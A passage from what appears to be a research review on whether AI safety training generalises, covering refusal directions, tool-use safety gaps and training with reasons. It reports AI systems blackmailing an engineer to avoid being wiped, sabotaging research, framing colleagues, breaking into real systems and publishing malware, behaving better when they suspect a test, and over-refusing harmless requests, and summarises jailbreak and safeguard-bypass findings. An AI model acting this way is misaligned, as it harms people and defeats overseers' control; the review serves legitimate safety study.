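The activations barely seem to move, while the features change a good deal, especially late in the network. Similarity scores can understate a change. A cosine similarity of 0.980 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees, so the activation has gained a perpendicular component about a fifth as long as itself. Features can exaggerate a change, because each one switches on only above a threshold and a slight shift can turn it on or off. Google also fitted the feature dictionary to the original model, so it may describe the fine-tuned one less accurately.

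Chopra also concludes that safety training acts unusually early in the network. Chopra looked for the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, then picked out those that switched an exceptional number of features on or off. Safety training had three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22, while each of the other tasks had one in layer 7 and at least one in layer 22. Chopra reports the layer 7 difference as 30 features against 10, but the method selects ten features per direction, so the claim rests on three directions against one in a single small model.

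The table gives little support to the idea that safety training acts early in the network. Safety training altered the features in layer 7 about as much as training on maths did, and less than training on sentence judgements did. Google had already trained the model to refuse harmful requests, so Chopra was measuring the effect of additional safety training. Early action remains a hypothesis worth testing on a base model.

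Of the 30 early features that safety training switched most often, six related to reasoning and only two to safety. None of the ten late features it switched most often related to safety. Many of these changes may be incidental, since maths training also disturbed features for computer code, which it had no obvious reason to affect. The counts therefore don't establish that safety training connected refusal to the model's reasoning. A language model also assigned the categories from automatic descriptions, which adds another source of error.

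Some researchers now doubt that they need a separate dictionary of features. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so researchers can study what it adds as well as what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that responds to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that describing a model's computation takes about as many neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and proposes, as a working hypothesis,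 that a network's own parts are its understandable building blocks.

When Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, they found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining. The comparison also helped with auditing. A Claude model had to identify the hidden behaviour that researchers had trained into each of 58 models. According to 新智元, it was right 40% of the time when it could see only the models' outputs, 61% when it could also push a model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75% when it had neuron readings as well.

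Integrated learning should reuse old concepts in this way, but rote learning might too, because a refusal tied to the word "bomb" could reuse neurons that already detect that word. The fine-tuned models in these tests also had unusual traits, such as secret triggers and false beliefs, so ordinary safety training may work differently.

### A bias that is always on

Models of that kind have a peculiarity that bears on the comparison. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. It ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

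$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\Big)$$

Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation in a middle layer at token $j$ of text $x_i$. When the researchers translated the average difference into words, they got "culinary" for a baking model and "stocks" for a financial one. Hardly any of the texts are about baking, so fine-tuning on cakes seems to affect how a model processes other text too. A language model given these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

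Such a bias is close to the opposite of integrated knowledge, because it is present whether or not the subject is relevant. It probably arises because every fine-tuning example has the same subject, so the model can improve its predictions by always favoring that subject. When the researchers removed the bias, the model did worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the bias, although in some cases the model then learned the intended material less well. With the mixture, a model has to learn both the material and when it applies.

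Training a model only on refusals might produce a similar constant push towards refusing. Developers usually avoid this by mixing safety examples with many more ordinary ones, as the Olmo team did. The paper therefore warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for chat training in general. A readable bias is good evidence that a model has learned something without its proper context, but a model without such a bias could still have learned its refusals by rote.

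### Few directions and few parts

In 2024, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* reported that refusal in open models of several families and sizes depended on one direction in the residual stream, and that suppressing this direction turned refusals off while adding it turned them on. Kissane and colleagues found that a similar direction already exists in some base models, which casts doubt on many people's interpretation of the paper as a sign that safety training installs a simple switch.

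Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network that refusals depend on. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites work that traced safety in Llama models to about 50 attention heads, and a more recent result in which a single neuron was enough to get past a model's safeguards. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that about 5% of neurons accounted for most of a model's safety. It used activation patching, which overwrites the activations of chosen neurons with their values from another run or another model. Patching only these neurons restored over 90% of safety performance without affecting general ability.

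Five percent of the neurons in a model with 460,000 is 23,000, so the change is less concentrated than the percentage suggests. Many of these neurons were also among the most important for helpfulness, though helpfulness required different patterns of activity from them. An add-on with its own separate machinery wouldn't share neurons this way. The overlap also somewhat supports the worry that training on other abilities could disturb safety.

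For comparison, Shone and Dunlap tried to make a model forget individual facts from pretraining by switching neurons off. 新智元 reports that 15 of the 18 facts took between 44 and 273 neurons to remove. The neurons generally represented related concepts. When the experimenters interfered with those linking *One Hundred Years of Solitude* to Gabriel García Márquez, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. This is roughly how integrated knowledge should behave, since the remaining links can still lead to a related answer when one breaks. A refusal that fails when one neuron changes seems much less well supported, though the experiments used different methods and standards for success.

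These experiments show what a refusal has to pass through, and therefore where it is fragile, but they don't show what leads up to it. A direction or neuron that controls refusal may be the last step of a rich assessment of the request or of a search for keywords, and blocking it would stop the refusal in either case.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Researchers usually find a refusal direction by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. A safety-trained model refuses most of the harmful ones, so the difference could reflect the harm, the refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a direction for harmfulness that is distinct from the one for refusal. Pushing a model's activations along the harmfulness direction could make it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along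 the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing whether it judged the instruction harmful.

Even without such intervention, a model's refusals can differ from its internal assessment of harm. Zhao and colleagues note in their summary that a model may internally classify a request as harmless and still refuse it. The reverse also happens, as they found that training a model to accept harmful instructions had minimal effect on its internal assessment of how harmful they were.

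A model's knowledge of harm may be integrated with the rest of what it knows even if its habit of refusing is not. Most of the material for learning what harm is comes from pretraining, in stories, laws, news reports and arguments about people who hurt each other. Safety training may add only a connection from that concept to the act of refusing. We then have to apply the psychological distinction to recognition and refusal separately. We would expect recognition of harm to carry over to many new situations and survive further fine-tuning, while refusal might do neither.

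Zhao and colleagues' results mostly fit this. They conclude that a model's recognition of harm holds up better than its decision to refuse when instructions vary. A detector based on the harmfulness signal matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to detect unsafe content, across several kinds of jailbreak. This is hard to reconcile with the results on artificial instructions, where the activations of jailbreaks looked like those of safe inputs. Some jailbreaks may prevent recognition while others leave it intact. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal before the model starts to reply, so they can evidently impair recognition.

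Steering experiments reveal more than experiments that only switch refusal off about how far safety is integrated with what a model knows, because they test the concept of harm separately from the act of refusing. But a direction that separates harmful test prompts from harmless ones might partly track their subject or tone rather than harm. A fair test would need pairs of prompts that differ only in whether anyone would get hurt. Also, if pretraining supplied most of the concept, its robustness isn't a result of safety training.

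Developers might therefore improve safety more by strengthening the connection than by teaching a model more about harm. HARC, a fine-tuning method, tries to do this by tying the two directions together in the user's prompt and throughout the reply. The HARC paper reports better safety with no loss of general ability. If most models lack this connection, HARC should help most on unfamiliar requests that a model already recognises as harmful but answers anyway.

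### The training method changes the computation

Most of these studies examined finished chat models, whose developers had used a mixture of methods. Nguyen and colleagues instead trained three base models themselves, each with 8 or 9 billion weights, in three ways. One was plain SFT on 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts. Another was SFT on the same prompts with reasoning added that explains the safety decision. The last was ORPO, which learns from pairs of replies as DPO does. They then tested the models on 420 harmful prompts, many of them disguised, and on 250 harmless prompts that look alarming:

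| Training | Llama: harmful replies | Gemma: harmful replies | Qwen: harmful replies | Llama: harmless refused | Gemma: harmless refused | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 65.5% | 72.1% | 33.3% | 6.0% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
| SFT | 34.3% | 31.0% | 7.4% | 59.6% | 36.0% | 62.4% |
| SFT with reasons | 6.7% | 7.9% | 4.3% | 42.8% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 34.4% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

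As we would expect from rote learning, models trained with plain SFT missed many harmful requests and refused many harmless ones, even though four-fifths of their training prompts were harmless. Adding reasons reduced both mistakes in all three models, but made much less difference on a separate set of 2,000 jailbreak prompts. ORPO gave the fewest harmful replies, but it trained on 11,179 pairs built from the safety data, so its lead may not come entirely from the method.

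Nguyen and colleagues also compared the refusal directions at each layer. In all three models, the directions produced by SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to those produced by SFT with reasons. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal after SFT or ORPO peaked between layers 22 and 30 and then declined. After SFT with reasons, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak.

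The patching results don't clearly support the idea that training with reasons integrates refusal by spreading it through the network. In Llama, the largest effect after plain SFT came from one attention head, which worked against refusal with a strength of 0.33. After SFT with reasons, the last MLP alone had an effect of 0.90 in favour of refusal, while ORPO spread the effect over several MLPs. In Gemma, plain SFT and ORPO, rather than SFT with reasons, spread the effect evenly, but both versions refused about a third of the harmless prompts, so a widely distributed refusal mechanism can still be poor at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones.

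Training with reasons may also look different simply because the model decides later whether to refuse. It has learned to reason first, so its refusal signal when it finishes reading a request might be weaker and less sharply peaked. Comparing the models at the moment each one decides would help show whether they compute refusal differently or only decide at different times.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that in most of the models the first layer already affected refusal, and take this as a sign that the concepts of harm come from pretraining. The result fits Zhao and colleagues' account but is weak evidence by itself. Representations in the earliest layers are still close to the words of the prompt, so a model that only reacted to alarming words would show an effect there too.

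Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile parts, safety that doesn't reduce general ability, and safe behaviour that developers can correct with small, targeted edits. None of the three methods had all of these properties. The last property may conflict with integration. If a model's safe behaviour draws on much of what it knows about people and consequences, it will be hard for a developer to correct, or an attacker to remove, with a small edit.

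## Where does safety training fail on unfamiliar requests?

A model can refuse an unfamiliar harmful request only if the request has some feature that the model learned to refuse during safety training. If that feature is harm itself, the model only needs to recognise the new request as harmful, but if it is a set of alarming words or the layout of a chat, the model will comply when those are missing. In 2023 Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt called this failure "mismatched generalisation", because pretraining gives a model abilities in many areas that safety training doesn't cover.

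But such a failure doesn't prove that the model learned by rote. Its training may have included no similar requests, and even a person who understands a rule can misjudge an unfamiliar situation. Training the model on a few examples of the new kind of request is one way to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests in chat but sends harmful emails when it has an email tool, and a developer trains it not to send threats. If the model had already connected refusal with harm and lacked only practice with the tool, it should then also decline to send fraudulent emails, whereas a rote learner should decline only the threats.

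### New wording and other languages

Rewording is the smallest change to a request, but it can still severely weaken safety training, as Latif and colleagues found with 20 styles. Gaps in the training data are a poor explanation unless they include missing wordings, and a model that needs to see every wording has learned by rote. The artificial-language experiments by Jain, Lubana and colleagues point the same way, since safety training on one token mostly failed to transfer to another with the same meaning.

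A developer could check this by training a model on refusals in 19 of the 20 styles and testing it on the one left out. If the model did well whichever style was left out, it would have learned to ignore style. If it kept failing on each new style, the developer would have to keep adding wordings.

Gaps in training coverage are a more plausible explanation when a request is in another language, which changes every word but not the meaning. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) examined 309,815 conversations in 20 languages in which users had given Claude a subjective task. Claude labelled the values in each reply, and the researchers reduced these to four scales. One scale runs from deference (which includes accommodating what the user wants) to caution (which includes reducing harm). Claude was most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic, even after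 the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

The study didn't count refusals, and this scale was one of the two that varied least between languages. Some of the difference may also be politeness. Anthropic doesn't know the cause, but suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data. To test that, a developer could pretrain several models on different amounts of Arabic, then give them all the same safety training in English only. If the models with a better command of Arabic also refused more reliably in Arabic, the training must have connected refusal to the meaning of a request.

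### From chat to tools

Many models can now make tool calls, which are structured commands that software carries out, for instance to fetch a patient's record or send a payment. Because a tool call doesn't begin with "I cannot" or "Sure", safety training that mainly affects the opening words of a reply might have little effect on it.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law to test this. They posed each request three times: in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus the kind of pressure that jailbreaks use. Simple programs checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or leaving out a required approval. Their main measure is

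$$\Delta=\frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

A high $\Delta$ means that refusals don't carry over, but it leaves out the requests that the model had answered in chat. We can recover the rate for those. If $r$ is the share of harmful requests refused in chat and $u$ is the share of all harmful requests that led to an unsafe call, the rate for requests answered in chat is

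$$\nu=\frac{u-r\Delta}{1-r}$$

For Llama 3.1 70B this is (0.289 − 0.760 × 0.229)/0.240, or about 0.48. Here are the results without added pressure, on 384 harmful requests per model:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe with tools, if refused in chat | Unsafe with tools, if answered in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
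| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Whatever made Llama refuse in chat also roughly halved its unsafe tool calls, but very little carried over for Qwen. Command R looks safest mainly because it seldom used tools. It made calls on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

The change in format may not explain the whole gap. The versions with tools named particular tools, so the wording changed too, and a model that refuses inconsistently would show some gap even between two chats. Pressure raised $\Delta$ only for Qwen (to 66%) and Mistral (to 35%). It made no difference for Llama or Command R and slightly lowered $\Delta$ for Gemma.

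In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older open models the same prompts with and without tools. They told the models that no bank transfer could exceed $1,000 and that splitting a payment to get around the limit was forbidden. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules. With a transfer tool, it broke or tried to break them in 63% of plain requests. The rate rose to 85% when the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment, but fell to 44% when the user claimed special authority and to 12% when the user pleaded an emergency.

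Llama seems to have broken the rules least often when the request sounded manipulative and most often when it sounded like routine bookkeeping. A model that had learned to react to suspicious language would behave this way. The pattern isn't general, because Mistral 7B broke no rules on plain requests but broke them in 18% of emergencies. It also did worst when the request was relabelled as routine bookkeeping, though, breaking the rules 76% of the time. The prompt set the limit, so the experiment tests obedience to a stated policy more than trained knowledge of harm. Refusing is also easy for a model without tools, since it can't transfer any money.

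Larger commercial models have the same problem. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models current in early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. All six sometimes refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. Even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of the jailbreak runs with that prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the model's final message, which comes after its tool calls, so in some cases the model may have fetched the data, seen what it was and declined to pass it on. That would be a late refusal rather than a contradiction, but it wouldn't prevent any harm done by the call itself.

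### Is the refusal missing or only unprompted?

Gick and Holyoak's students often had the idea they needed and used it only after a hint. A safety reminder in the system prompt is a similar hint, and Gupta and colleagues tried one. These are the shares of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call, without added pressure:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety reminder | Prompt encouraging tool use |
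|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Gemma had apparently learned well enough which calls were harmful and needed only a reminder in the prompt to apply that knowledge. The reminder had almost no effect on Mistral, which looks more like a gap in what the model learned. But the reminder included explicit constraints, so it may have supplied some of the missing knowledge or just made the models less likely to use tools for any request.

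Gupta and colleagues also found that in four of the five models, activation along the refusal direction was weaker when tools were available. Between one safe and one unsafe case, the unsafe one had the weaker activation 76% to 86% of the time. But when they restored the activation to its level in chat, most models still made most of their unsafe tool calls. When an unsafe call did disappear, the model usually made no call at all rather than a safer one.

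This suggests that tools weaken something connected with refusal, but not whether they weaken the recognition of harm or the step from recognition to refusal. Removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more, so in those models it can't simply turn refusal on.

Safety training on text alone can change tool use in some models. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested whether models trained to refuse harmful requests in writing would also hold back calls to a retrieval tool. In three combinations of model and training recipe they did, and they kept using the tool for harmless requests. None of that training covered the tool, so missing coverage can't by itself explain why safety training fails in general. The same recipe failed with other models. Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stopped making harmless calls, and Qwen2.5-7B produced the same tool-call tokens over and over. This was a pilot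 with one run each, so we can't yet say what distinguishes the models in which it worked.

A model that has learned safety with one tool may transfer it to others more easily. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up several defences using 55 tasks with a file system and tested them on eight other kinds of software, including a database, an online shop and a discussion site. Attacks on the unprotected agents succeeded 41.0% to 63.4% of the time. One existing defence, MAGE, lowered this to between 15.9% and 33.6%, and the paper's own method lowered it further in nearly every case. The common-elements theory can also explain this, since all nine settings shared the format of tool calls. The theory doesn't easily explain why text-only training succeeds in some models, unless the idea of harm counts as a shared element.

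### Long tasks without supervision

An autonomous model may work for hours and make hundreds of decisions with no user present. Its opportunities to do harm come up as steps towards a goal, often steps that nobody requested. This is very different from a chat in which someone asks how to break into a house.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned reward hacking in RL on coding tasks became misaligned in unrelated tests. Safety training on ordinary chats repaired the models' behaviour in chat, but they still behaved badly in agentic settings. The models may have learned the safe behaviour by rote, but the result is explained just as well by the lack of agentic examples in the safety training. Researchers could test between these explanations by adding agentic safety training on one kind of misconduct, such as sabotage, and checking whether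 the model also stopped other kinds.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* is a partial replication by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, who repeated the reward-hacking stage with open models. In their main version, they trained a base model on about 70,000 documents describing the hacks, briefly trained it to follow instructions, and then ran RL on coding problems it could cheat on. They measured misbehaviour straight afterwards, without any chat training to repair the model first.

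One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model gave misaligned answers to 2.5% of the questions in one set and 5.5% in another, but it misbehaved 65% of the time in a scenario that tested whether it would frame a colleague. A second run of the same model reached 39% in that scenario, and two runs of the larger Olmo reached 25% and 15%. So a model can answer questions well and still behave badly in a scenario before anyone tries to repair it through chat. Part of the gap that Anthropic found may come from where this misalignment tends to show up, as well as from how far the safety training reached. However, Golechha and colleagues didn't see high rates consistently, and the smaller Olmo drifted slightly towards misalignment even when it had no chance to cheat.

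Failures have also occurred outside the laboratory. Anthropic's 2026 assessment of four incidents describes how Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the exercises wrongly and left them connected. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The models ran without the extra safeguards that protect the commercial products.

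Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, those copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. When the investigators restarted the model partway through the task with clearer evidence, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company calls this biased reasoning.

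Neither rote learning nor missing coverage explains this very well. The model read the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish, so it didn't lack the knowledge, and the wording didn't hide the danger. Having a task to finish seems to have affected how it interpreted the evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 was a simpler case. It recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Like Gemma with its safety reminder, it could apply the principle once something prompted it to.

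Some evidence also suggests that safety training fails on situations it didn't cover. After the company added more alignment training environments to RL, its models showed less biased reasoning on a test kept separate from training. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The company found no single cause for the bias and only suspects that the new environments account for the improvement. If they do, the models learned more than how to handle the particular situations they practised. A harder test would use a whole type of work excluded from training, such as managing money.

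### When the model suspects a test

In the simulated version, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. So the 30% might overstate how often they would do harm in a real setting. Or they might convince themselves that the real internet is simulated too, as Mythos 5 had, and do harm there as well.

A model may also behave better because it thinks someone is testing it. This makes it harder to interpret the results of the training against covert action that OpenAI and Apollo Research described in September 2025. Covert action means breaking a rule or withholding something important while hiding it from the people in charge. The training made such behaviour much rarer without eliminating it, but the models often recognised the tests as tests, so some of the improvement may reflect a rule like "behave well when watched". That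 rule would still be rote, but its cue would be the presence of an examiner rather than a word in the request. Researchers could check for it by changing how test-like a scenario looks while keeping the opportunity for harm the same. If misconduct rose as the signs of a test disappeared, the model would have learned to rely on those signs.

People inside AI companies don't regard the general problem as solved. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on Anthropic's models, so this judgement deserves weight, though it isn't a measurement. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes a similar view from Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment.

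OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents instead of chats. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in tests that resembled them, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. In more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, models trained on documents about aligned AI did not behave substantially differently from those trained on documents about misaligned AI. OpenAI presents these as early results for one model and one kind of training.

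Some safety training carries over well to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents tuned each method against public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits that lasted several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These failures were already known and had good tests, so the agents had clear targets. By contrast, nobody at Anthropic had thought to test a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

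### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. If a model learns refusals by rote, we would expect it to over-refuse and also to answer some harmful requests. The models that Nguyen and colleagues trained with plain SFT made both mistakes. Stricter refusal training can't fix both if the model is responding to the wrong feature.

Gaps in coverage can also cause over-refusal, as when a training set contains dangerous questions about poisons but no innocent ones. The remedy would be to add harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones. If adding innocent questions about poisons also stopped a model from refusing innocent questions about explosives, it would have learned to base refusals on whether anyone could get hurt, rather than the list of exceptions it would have learned if it improved only on poisons.

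A model with tools over-refuses when it doesn't make a call it should have made. After the text-only refusal training in *Before Retrieval Begins*, Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls, but it also used the tool for only 80.7% of the harmless requests. When Gupta and colleagues pushed activations towards refusal, they could eliminate nearly all unsafe calls only by pushing so hard that the models also stopped making harmless ones or wrote poor answers.

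These results come from different models and tests at about the same time, so they don't show whether over-refusal has fallen as models have improved. A lower rate wouldn't necessarily be an improvement either, because a model can refuse less by becoming less careful. *AgentBoundary* (2026) therefore scores over-refusal and missed harm together, on 2,787 families of tasks that vary what an agent may do and what its actions would cause. No system reliably both finished authorised work and blocked hidden harm. But the two goals don't have to conflict. When the researchers added a component that corrects an agent's reasoning before it acts, all ten systems they tried completed more authorised work, and eight blocked hidden harm at least as well as before.

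## Does teaching the reasons make safety training carry over?

Developers can't train a model on every tool, language and task it will encounter. They want it to handle new cases by applying the reasons behind the cases it has practised, as Judd's boys changed their aim once they understood refraction. According to Thorndike and Woodworth's theory, teaching the reasons should help only if it makes the practice more like the test. Kutasov and colleagues came close to testing this by training Claude on equally familiar scenarios with and without reasons.

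### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

In the best-known agentic test, a model handling a company's email reads that it is about to be wiped and that the man in charge of the wipe is having an affair. Kutasov and colleagues report in a shorter version of their article that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him up to 96% of the time.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes: faulty rewards for good behaviour, a bad side effect of training on skills such as coding, and a gap in the safety training. They concluded that it was mostly the gap. Claude 4's safety training had included almost no practice with tools, so the model apparently treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. They describe this as reverting to the pretraining prior, meaning the expectations about AI behaviour that a model picks up from ordinary text, including science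 fiction.

In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. The researchers also ran a scaled-down version of the safety training on a smaller model. If faulty rewards were causing the misbehaviour, it should have risen, but it fell slightly and then levelled off. This is weaker evidence against a side effect of coding or maths training, because the run concentrated on safety data. The researchers then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Misbehaviour fell significantly, even though the stories weren't about blackmail and the later training stayed the same.

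### The same refusals, with and without reasons

They first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on good behaviour in situations like the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 replies in which the model didn't use the unethical method, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Average misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

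Next, the researchers generated replies with an extra instruction in the system prompt. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about its role, to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the training data contained only the scenario and the reply. The model also avoided misbehaving in these replies, but it more often reasoned openly about ethics and values. Training on these replies reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

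Both datasets showed correct behaviour in scenarios very close to the tests, so that closeness can't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. The results were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to exactly 8,000 replies. The difference is the best single piece of evidence that reasons help.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons, though. The extra instruction also asked for openness and deference to humans, so it may have changed what the model did as well as how it explained itself. Some of the plain replies also did the assigned work and ignored the chance to cheat, which fits the rule "never sabotage anyone" but also "finish the urgent job first". A reply that discusses the temptation makes it much clearer which rule it illustrates.

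The model might also have learned something fairly shallow from the reasoning. Qi and colleagues found that base models rarely give harmful instructions after an opening such as "I cannot". Similarly, a model that has learned to begin with a paragraph on its ethical obligations may rarely go on to blackmail anyone, whether or not it understands the paragraph.

### Advice to someone else

If Claude had only learned to put such a paragraph in front of its actions, training that contains no actions shouldn't help much. The advice dataset tests this well, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude has no tools and nothing at stake. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold. It suggests finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and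 asks whether the company could speed up the approvals instead.

| Added training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Right actions in similar scenarios, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Right actions with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Right actions with ethical reasoning, 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | 1% |
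| Advice, without rewriting the users' questions | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting Claude's replies | 19% |

In a broader audit, the advice also led to better results than the test-like scenarios, and Anthropic's released models show the same contrast. After the company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, the model's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on those scenarios. According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, so we can no longer use the score to tell which models learned something general.

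The last row of the table makes the effect of teaching reasons less clear. Claude first drafted each reply with a prompt containing the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. A fresh copy of Claude then rewrote the draft to fit the constitution better. The drafts presumably gave reasons too, yet training on the drafts reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 19%.

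So reasons alone weren't enough, and Kutasov and colleagues don't isolate what the rewriting improved. It may have replaced vague reasons with good ones, which would fit Gick and Holyoak's finding that the people who best described what two stories had in common were the most likely to solve the new puzzle. But the rewriting may also have corrected bad advice, in which case the improvement came from better examples and the explanations mattered less.

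The advice was also more like the tests than it seems. The researchers began by telling Claude they were worried about an AI willing to take extreme action for its own interests, and asked which principles in the constitution were relevant. Most of the users could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting around oversight, which is also the temptation in the tests. So the advice differed from the tests in format and purpose but involved a similar principle. A defender of the common-elements theory could call that principle a shared element, but would then be conceding most of what Judd argued for.

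Another of their experiments fits the common-elements theory better. They ran RL on chats in which a user makes a harmful request, and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of these chats. The requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful, but misbehaviour in the agentic tests fell faster, by a small but significant amount. The additions didn't explain why harm is wrong. They may have helped by making the chats look more like agentic work, or just by making them more varied. We can't tell which, because the researchers added the tool descriptions and the varied prompts together.

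### Documents before examples

Anthropic has also moved from listing principles in its 2022 constitution to explaining who Claude should be and why in a later document, according to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*. Kutasov and colleagues generated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the current constitution, along with stories in which an AI behaves well and the narration gives the AI's reasons. They used these texts for synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the method Slocum and colleagues used to plant facts. With enough texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the constitution doesn't directly mention situations like those in the tests.

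About 12,000 of the stories showed an AI with good "mental health", such as one that sets boundaries or stays calm in a hard conversation. Adding these to the documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether that theme matters or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have the same effect.

They also checked whether the improvement survived RL. They took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had learned the constitution from documents, and trained them all with RL. The versions that started out better behaved stayed ahead throughout. However, this RL rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents.

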